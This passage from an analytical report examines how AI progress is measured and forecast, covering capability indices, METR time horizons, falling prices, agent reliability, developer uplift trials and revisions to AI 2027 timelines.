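Lewis pointed out that the ECI's straight line and METR's upward curve can show the same progress on different axes. According to Epoch AI, 5 ECI points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, if the index gains 14 points in a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times, which is about sevenfold growth. At the older pace of 6 points a year, it would grow 2.3-fold.

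Ho and colleagues derived a similar conversion by fitting a straight line between their capability scores and the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be perfect). In their original units, the best models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, which corresponds to time horizons growing 7.6-fold a year.

These figures are close to METR's growth rate of 6.9-fold a year for models since 2023, but they aren't fully independent of it, because the conversion comes from METR's results. Still, METR's horizons could hardly track the index this closely if large errors in its human times had distorted the whole trend.

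Adding a fixed number of points to a model's ECI score multiplies its odds of a right answer on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. Fourteen points multiply the odds by about 19 on ARC-AGI, enough to take a model from 20% to 82%, and by three on WeirdML, enough to take it from 20% to 43%. The same data would therefore show exponential growth if plotted as odds instead of ECI points.

"AI progress is linear" and "AI progress is exponential" can both be true of the same models, so arguing about which is right is pointless unless both sides name the quantity they mean. A change of pace matters more, because it bends the line on both the ECI chart and a logarithmic chart of time horizons. If the pace did roughly double in 2024, time horizons have grown faster than a single exponential since 2023.

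### The falling price of a given score

Progress can also mean getting the same performance for less money. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They compared the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. The price fell by an average of 47% a quarter, which leaves about 8% of the original price after a year.

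One of their examples is the price of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, the cheapest way to reach that score cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical.

How fast prices fall depends on the kind of task and on how new the level of performance is. Prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics. The price of achieving a given score was falling 75-fold a year when the score first became achievable, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competitors catch up. An organisation that applies the average rate to a two-year-old capability will therefore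 overestimate its savings.

Other estimates vary widely. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of anything from 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold. Economists who follow the prices of the models on sale, adjusting for quality, find much slower declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares several ways of measuring the price per *token*, the fragment of a word by which developers usually charge:

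| What the researchers followed | Fall in price per year |
|---|---|
| Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score (Roodman and Bye) | 92%, or 13-fold |
| List price per token, adjusted for capability, speed and other features | about 70%, or 3.3-fold |
| Average price per token that customers paid | 17% |
| List price per token of the same model version | 14% |

The differences depend mostly on what the buyer does. Someone who stays with one model version sees its price fall slowly or not at all. When the same researchers gave heavily used versions more weight, the price of staying with one version rose by about 11% a year, because the introductory prices of two popular models had gone up. The average price that customers paid per token fell by 17% a year, which the researchers attribute to buyers moving to cheaper capability. To get close to the 13-fold fall, a buyer would have to hold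 the required performance fixed and keep switching to the cheapest model that meets it.

The price per token can also fall without making work cheaper, because reasoning models use many more tokens per task. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted token prices fall by roughly half each year, but finds no matching fall in the price of a completed task. The token price estimate changes substantially when it excludes benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. Roodman and Bye account for the number of tokens used by costing whole answers to exam questions, but these questions are much simpler than tasks at work. A commenter on their article pointed out that real work also involves retries, checking and a person who approves the result. Another suspected that investors' money was subsidising some of the price cuts, in which case they might not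 last.

### The falling cost of training

Ho and colleagues also estimated that developers need about six times less computing each year to train a model of a given capability. To calculate this, they had to separate the gains that came from better methods from those that came from simply using more computing. Their formula is

C = k × log F + b

where F is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The number k describes how much capability extra computing buys, and b describes how good the training methods are.

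The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models differ in size but share the same training methods, so differences in capability should come from computing alone. The average k was 0.168. Subtracting the contribution of computing from the capability of each frontier model leaves a remainder, b, which rose by 0.297 a year. Matching a year's rise in b with computing alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much computing.

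This estimate is very rough. Because k appears in an exponent, a modest error in k changes the result a lot. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using the second Llama generation and 20-fold using Llama 3.1, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With statistical error included, the yearly gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1, meaning no gain, to a factor of 50. The researchers also had to assume that k is the same for small and large models, which they did not have the data to test.

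Training efficiency affects most organisations only indirectly. It influences how many developers can afford to match today's best model, and so how much choice buyers will have in a year or two, but it does not directly lower what buyers pay.

### Which unit answers which question?

If time horizons grow tenfold a year and prices fall 13-fold, the two rates don't multiply to make AI 130 times better value. The price estimate holds performance fixed, while the time horizon follows the best model available, which may cost more than its predecessor. A buyer can get the same performance for less money or better performance at the new model's price, but not the full benefit of both on the same task. Better training methods contribute to both trends, so counting them as a third improvement would double-count them.

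The ECI is most useful for comparing models with each other. For example, Epoch AI gives the August 2026 version of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 155.2, about the same as GPT-5.2 Pro had the previous December. An organisation that chose DeepSeek V4 Pro for its price or downloadable weights would be about eight months behind the frontier, which may be acceptable. The index doesn't measure whether either model is good enough for that organisation's work.

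| Unit | One year of progress | Planning question |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on software tasks | 7 times longer at the rate since 2023, 10 times at the latest rate | How long a programming task might we give an agent next year? |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points, or about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Is progress speeding up, and how far behind the best model is a cheaper one? |
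| Score on one benchmark | From 20% to 82% on ARC-AGI, but only to 43% on WeirdML | How soon might models pass a test that resembles our own work? |
| Price of a given score | 13 times lower on average, and about 5 times lower once the score is two years old | What might today's performance cost next year if we are willing to switch models? |
| Computing needed to train a given capability | About 6 times less, with a range from no change to 50 times less | How many suppliers might be able to match today's best model? |

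## Does a jump in test scores mean a jump in useful work?

A model with a time horizon of four hours will not finish every task that takes a person less than four hours. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR warned against assuming that people can safely delegate any task shorter than the horizon. It added that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can automate.

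### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose a job has ten steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing the job is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, the chance is about 90%.

| Steps in the job | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
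| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |

Small gains in accuracy per step make a big difference to long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing a job of 13 or 14 steps. At 99%, it has an even chance of finishing 69 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job the agent can finish. A time horizon that doubles every few months could therefore reflect an error rate that halves every few months.

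High reliability is much harder to reach. METR says some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is 98% or more, because failures are serious and hard to spot. In this simple model, the jobs an AI completes 98% of the time are 1/34 as long as those it completes half the time, so a four-hour horizon shrinks to seven minutes. METR's logistic curve, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling, gives less than three minutes. Both figures are calculated rather than measured. METR fits each AI model's whole curve with only two numbers, so improving on very long tasks can even shorten a model's 80% horizon.

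Real agents can do better than the table, because they sometimes notice and fix their own mistakes. An agent that is right 95% of the time and repairs half its errors would finish the ten-step job 78% of the time. Agents can also fail in ways the table leaves out. An agent that misreads the instructions at the start may do every later step correctly and still produce a useless result.

### What a failed attempt costs

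An agent with a 50% success rate can still save time if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a task takes a person four hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 10 minutes and checking the result takes 30, and if the agent fails, the person does the whole task. On average the person spends 10 + 30 + 0.5 × 240 = 160 minutes, a third less than without the agent.

If checking takes two hours instead, the average is 250 minutes, and delegating wastes time. A person could skip the check only if they trusted the agent almost completely, which is why METR's 98% applies to work that is hard to verify. By contrast, Lewis points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that for something like a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

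The same example shows why doubling the horizon doesn't double the automation. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, an increase from four hours to eight raises the success rate on a four-hour task from 50% to 65%. If checking takes 30 minutes, the person's average time falls from 160 minutes to about 125, a saving of just over a fifth. METR adds that a better agent may need help half as often, but its remaining failures tend to be more complicated, so each one takes a person longer to sort out.

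Estimating a gain in speed from a horizon would require records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and finishing the work themselves. METR suggests using screen recordings or logs from coding tools. Most organisations could collect such records on their own work and would learn more from them than from a published horizon.

### Work that doesn't resemble the tests

In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) asked why AI had automated so little work if it could do most tasks that take people an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them.

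Part of the answer is that the one-hour horizon applied to software. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. In July 2025, METR found that horizons in software and reasoning were doubling every two to six months, and noisier data from other fields suggested a similar trend. If that similarity holds, visual computer use, where horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than in software, is five to seven doublings behind. That is a delay of around two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, or three to four years if they double every seven months.

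Even within software, the tests are tidier than most jobs. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task messy, such as mistakes that can't be undone, or no easy way to tell whether an attempt has worked. Messiness lowered AI's performance more than people's. AI improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, but even the messier tasks were fairly neat. None scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

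In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects to what people infer from the chart. Researchers and businesspeople share it and suggest, often explicitly, that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. To support that conclusion, METR's tasks would have to be realistic, and Witkin says they are not.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, need little background knowledge and involve no conversation with a person, although most human projects that last months require collaboration. Test designers also tend to pick tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in a year or two, which could make progress look faster than it is across all work. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, also produced an unexplained result. Better-paid jobs should take longer, but a job's price did not predict whether models would succeed.

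Witkin's objection is a good reason not to read the horizon as a forecast of job losses. It casts much less doubt on the growth rate for software, because the older models were tested on equally artificial tasks.

### How often agents finish OpenAI's own tasks

Companies that build AI can see how agents do on real assignments. OpenAI has published such figures for its research staff, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished far more tasks without help in October than in March:

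| Estimated human time for the task | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems and 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves a model to users, so a single average would mislead a manager about both.

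OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes how the company first measured success. An AI agent classified each session by outcome and estimated how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed some of the work that is hardest to judge. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI has since updated the method, so the November percentages aren't directly comparable with those published in September.

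OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If they learn which tasks suit agents, the success rate rises even if the agents stay the same. If they respond to better agents by handing over harder tasks, the rate understates the improvement. Some evidence suggests that people are becoming more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in about six months.

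The improvement is probably real, since the share of tasks that agents finished without help at least doubled in both bands, but nobody can say how much of it came from better models. The success rate itself is easier to use than the change in it. In October, agents working for expert users at one of the leading developers still failed to finish most two-to-four-hour tasks without help.

### A thirtyfold gap?

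Naam argues that figures like these contradict the benchmark charts. He took the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time and compared it with the METR horizon implied by the same models' ECI scores. The implied horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. On 1 September 2026, the frontier ECI trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which works out at about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict.

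Errors in METR's human times can't explain a gap this large alone, since ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by only a factor of 2.3. In an addendum, Naam answers three other objections from his readers.

One possibility is that the ECI is the wrong measure. Converting a score into hours magnifies errors, because 5 points correspond to about one doubling, so an error of 10 points changes the result about fourfold. METR's November measurements suggest that the conversion gives too many hours. The best public models it measured reached up to 27 hours at 50% success, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which gives about five hours at 80%. Using five hours instead of the converted figure of 26.7 cuts the frontier gap from 133-fold to about 25-fold. The 33-fold figure relies on the same kind of conversion, so it is probably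 too high as well.

Another objection is that some tasks are impossible for any agent to finish alone, perhaps because they need a permission or a fact that only the researcher has. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, that would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If 20% were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

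OpenAI's percentages fit this explanation. Drawing METR's curve through the geometric midpoints of the two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is very rough because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But it shows how Naam can find little growth at 80% success while the success rate on longer tasks doubles.

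The third objection is that Anthropic, which has published much less data about its own use of agents, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. This is evidence of useful work, but it doesn't explain Naam's gap. That would take a 33-fold lead, which is five doublings, or 18 months at the fastest measured rate. OpenAI's best model roughly ties Anthropic's on the ECI.

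Naam is right that benchmark hours greatly exceed what agents finish unaided inside these companies, but his multiples exaggerate the gap. At 50% success, the rough figure of 2.2 hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27. Much of that difference could come from whose working time is counted, since METR's contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers on one set of problems. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, the two results may be nearly consistent about what the models can do. An organisation with experienced staff should still expect its own horizon to be roughly a tenth of the published one. It should also include impossible tasks when it estimates savings, since its staff will have to deal with them.

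### Tasks that need judgement

No program can check a choice of research direction, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Kinniment and colleagues therefore tested models on judgement as well as on tasks with checkable answers.

METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, but Newsroom America reports that the designs had improved. A year earlier, METR rated such work "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". In another test, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Ratings like these have no natural unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

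METR's tests of individual models show the same unevenness. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model in METR's earlier tests had solved. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritise. By November, METR (2026) had found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but still thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

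AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more realistic test. The researchers took two unpublished papers, asked their authors to write down the main research questions, and gave those questions to frontier agents with thousands of dollars to spend on the work. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers concluded that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though two papers are a small sample.

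Agents' weak judgement limits how much they can speed up a project, even when they execute well. Suppose agents make 60% of a project ten times faster and leave the other 40% unchanged. The project then takes 46% as long, so it is only 2.2 times faster. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster. OpenAI similarly expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort. In its September report, high-level planning was a minimal fraction of agents' output, and people still set the priorities.

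### Measuring whether people work faster

The most direct test is to give people AI at random and time them. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

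The tools in that trial are now far out of date, since the best model of the time had a horizon of about an hour. The misjudgement still matters because many organisations measure the benefit of AI by asking staff. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents. That answer shows how much researchers value the agents, but it can't replace a timed comparison.

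METR ran a larger trial from August 2025 and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include no effect.

METR considered even these figures unreliable because improvements in the tools had made the trial harder to run. Some developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so leaving them out makes the benefit look smaller. Others ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a turn to other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. There is now good reason to discard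 the 19% slowdown, but no equally careful trial of current tools has replaced it.

### Sudden surges or a rising tide

Organisations also need to know whether AI will take over a kind of work abruptly or improve at it slowly. Mertens and colleagues (2026), of the research group MIT FutureTech, compare the two possibilities in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at a small set of tasks, while in a rising tide, its success rates climb gradually across many tasks at once.

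"Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides" took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and collected over 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on them from people who do those jobs. It found little evidence that AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks at a time, and a lot of evidence that it improves gradually across many tasks. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, AI's success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025.

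The starting level is surprisingly high, given that METR's horizon for GPT-4o, a model of the same period, was about six minutes. Writing that a worker considers just good enough is much easier to produce than a program that must pass every test. Benchmark hours can therefore understate what AI does in an office as well as overstate it. But growth was slower than in software. The odds of success almost doubled in 15 months, while OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours imply that the odds nearly tripled in seven months.

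METR's curve also implies a fairly gradual change, although Mertens and colleagues contrast their finding with METR's. With a slope of 0.6, the average success rate on tasks of a given length takes four doublings to climb from 23% to 77%. That is 14 months at the fastest measured rate and more than two years at a doubling every seven months.

Performance on a single task can jump even when the average rises gradually. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model usually succeeds on every attempt at a task or fails on every attempt, so a new release can turn consistent failure into consistent success. A firm that uses AI for hundreds of varied tasks will mostly see gradual improvement, but one that depends on a single process, such as reading a particular kind of insurance claim, may find that AI is useless for it one quarter and reliable the next. It can detect the change only by running the same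 sample of its claims through each new model.

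## How far ahead can the trend be projected?

Projecting the trend requires choosing a starting level and a growth rate. An error in the starting level changes every projection by the same factor, while an error in the growth rate compounds over time.

Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. The table projects from that figure using METR's original doubling time of seven months and its latest of 3.6 months.

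| Months ahead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36 hours | 48 hours | 1.3 |
| 6 | 49 hours | 86 hours | 1.8 |
| 12 | 89 hours | 272 hours | 3.1 |
| 24 | 290 hours | 2,740 hours | 9.4 |

The ratio between the two projections doubles every 7.4 months. Two years ahead, the slower rate gives 272 hours, or about seven 40-hour weeks of work, and the faster rate gives 2,740 hours, or about 69 weeks. At the slower rate, models reach the 272-hour mark 11 months later than at the faster rate, and the 2,740-hour mark nearly two years later.

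### How forecast errors grow

Other technologies have longer records than AI, so they give a better idea of how quickly such projections go wrong. In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. They made forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time, and compared them with the actual costs.

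Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year it moves by a steady amount (the drift) plus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so if a lucky year lowers costs, the next year starts from the lower level. The more common method fits a straight line and treats each year's departure from it as temporary. They found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

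To forecast τ years ahead, they start from the latest value and add τ times the average yearly change over the past m years. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and if each has a variance of K², then τ independent shocks have a variance of τK². The estimated drift is also slightly wrong, because it is an average over only m past shocks. That average has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying the drift by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

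variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m).

With five years of data, uncertainty about the drift accounts for a sixth of the variance one year ahead, half of it five years ahead, and more than half beyond that. Because K also has to be estimated, Farmer and Lafond multiply the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five years of data and close to 1 for 30.

The formula assumes constant drift and independent, normally distributed shocks. Real shocks tend to persist, with one good year making another more likely, so Farmer and Lafond also derived a version that allows for this. With five years of data, moderate persistence (θ = 0.5 in their notation) hardly changes the variance one year ahead but raises it by more than half five years ahead. Their data also contained sudden changes of trend, which they did not model but judged too small and too rare to make forecasting useless.

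Their choice of technologies matters too. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The formula therefore describes technologies that kept improving over the whole record, and nobody can be sure in advance that a technology will be one of them.

### Applying the formula to time horizons

Using the formula for AI requires a value for K, the typical size of a yearly shock. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's horizon at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These are 2.0 and 2.7 doublings a year, and METR's latest figure is 3.3. The standard deviation of the three numbers is about 0.7 doublings. With seven years of data, the formula then gives these typical errors:

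| Years ahead | Typical error in doublings | Typical error as a factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

A forecast of 100 hours for a year from now would typically be off by a factor of nearly two in either direction, and about a third of such forecasts would miss by more.

These errors are probably too small. The three yearly rates rise steadily instead of scattering around an average, which suggests that the drift has changed. If the current trend began in 2024, it is less than three years old, which is too short for the formula because it needs more than three yearly changes. Shorter steps, such as quarters, would provide enough changes, but few frontier models come out in a quarter and their measured horizons are noisy.

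Farmer and Lafond also found that faster-improving technologies had larger shocks. On average, K was 0.02 plus about three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement, both in natural logarithms. The fastest technology in their data was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell by 57% a year. On the same logarithmic scale, METR's horizon grows almost three times as fast. If the relationship held that far outside the data, K would be about 2.6 doublings and a one-year forecast would typically be wrong by a factor of ten. AI progress so far has been much steadier than this would imply.

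Costs in dollars are also easier to follow than time horizons. Farmer and Lafond warn that forecasts are less reliable when the unit changes meaning, as with the price of a television that gets better every year. METR has changed its tasks twice in 2026. Nguyen and Fithian add that equal multiples of task length are not equally hard, so past doublings may be a poor guide to how hard the next ones will be.

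The direction of a trend can be much safer to forecast than its size. Farmer and Lafond's range of likely solar panel prices for 2030 was wide, but they gave only about a 5% chance that the price would be as high as in 2013.

### How projections for 2026 turned out

In February 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of one hour. METR's later estimates show how well a projection from that point would have done. The table projects the horizon at two doubling times, the long-run seven months and the 143 days that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models.

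| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected, doubling every 7 months | 2.4 hours | 8 hours |
| Projected, doubling every 143 days | 3.8 hours | 22 hours |
| METR's estimate for the best public model | 5.3 hours | 27 hours |

Projections from the long-run rate were too low by a factor of 2.2 after nine months and 3.4 after 21. Projections from the 2024 rate alone were far more accurate, but few people in early 2025 would have been confident enough to rely on that rate, because it came from a handful of models. METR also used different tasks for each of the three dates, so part of each error may come from the measurements.

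Forecasts from an informal poll of METR's staff in late 2025 did well. The best measured horizon at the time was 2 hours 42 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On average, the staff gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these implies even odds of passing about 22 hours. Some readers thought this was far above the trend, and it was if they assumed a seven-month doubling time, which would have given about ten hours. The poll had only 10 answers to one question and 12 to the other. The respondents also gave only about a 60% chance that METR would be able to report a comparable figure at all.

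Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026. The best model at the time, Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. She noted that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

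Three weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. METR's set included 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once. In March, Cotra wrote that her January forecast already looked much too conservative, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

The November result of 27 hours is close to Cotra's January median and about a quarter of her March guess. If growth continues at the latest rate, the best public models will reach about 35 hours at the end of December, still inside her January range. The change of tasks makes the comparison less exact, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the March guess and the result. When METR changed its tasks in January, the largest effect it reported for any model was a factor of 2.3, while Cotra's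 March guess was too high by a factor of 3.7. The comparison is also inexact because her guess was about AI agents in general, and companies have stronger models than the ones they have released.

Her March reasoning shows how a single measurement can distort a projection. Starting from 12 hours in early February and doubling every 3.6 months gives 96 hours at the end of December, so her growth rate was close to METR's later estimate. The problem was probably the starting level, which was very uncertain. Starting from the seven hours that METR got when it left out the public tasks would have given less than 60 hours. Her January forecast, which relied on the longer trend and a wide range, held up better than the March revision.

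### AI 2027 and other forecasts

The best-known long-range forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI agents improve until they can do AI research, then speed up that research, which leads to superhuman AI during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later stressed that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

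In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. The quantities they could measure had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, after more data came in, they raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65% of the pace, a year of predicted progress takes about 18 months.

The average hides large differences between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace implied by the scenario's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the published graph, which contained an error. Even if the horizon was on pace, Naam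 calculates that the scenario's horizons were more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, so a forecast that is right about a benchmark can still mislead someone who reads it as a forecast of work.

A panel of forecasters had similar trouble over less than a year. Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey expected a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% at the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. In terms of odds, that forecast was too high by a factor of 1.7. The respondents also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, an error of similar size in the opposite direction.

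In later revisions to AI 2027, two of its writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecast when companies will have an *automated coder*, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By November they were forecasting a more demanding milestone, the *superhuman AI researcher*, which a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

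| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In less than a year, Lifland's date came forward by more than four years, even though the milestone had become harder.

The April change shows how modest changes in assumptions can produce such large revisions. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year of work instead of three. If the 80% horizon was about an hour at the start of 2026 and a working year has 2,000 hours, reaching three years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching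 one year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about two years. The forecasters' own model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it assumes that AI speeds up research.

By August, the group had less confidence in this method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to an automated coder. They added two approaches, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on revenue, and their dates hardly changed. Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and the dates moved by years.

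### Is AI research speeding itself up?

For that assessment, METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the estimate covered only well-specified tasks.

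The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

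METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. This matters for a projection because a speed-up caused by AI could reinforce itself, unlike one caused by a burst of hiring or a large purchase of chips.

Outsiders cannot check most of the argument because Anthropic redacted evidence to avoid helping other developers. According to METR, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's access makes its judgement worth more than an outsider's guess, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

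Mowshowitz notes that the published scores of the public models alone could also show a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models in METR's data make that reading hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted the data with both a jump and a change of slope, and got a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A projection should include only the change of slope, because a jump to a larger model may not happen again. If the index rises 29 points a year at 1.9 times the earlier slope, it rises about four points a year less at 1.63 times. If Anthropic's scale matches Epoch AI's, those four points are a little less than one doubling of the time horizon.

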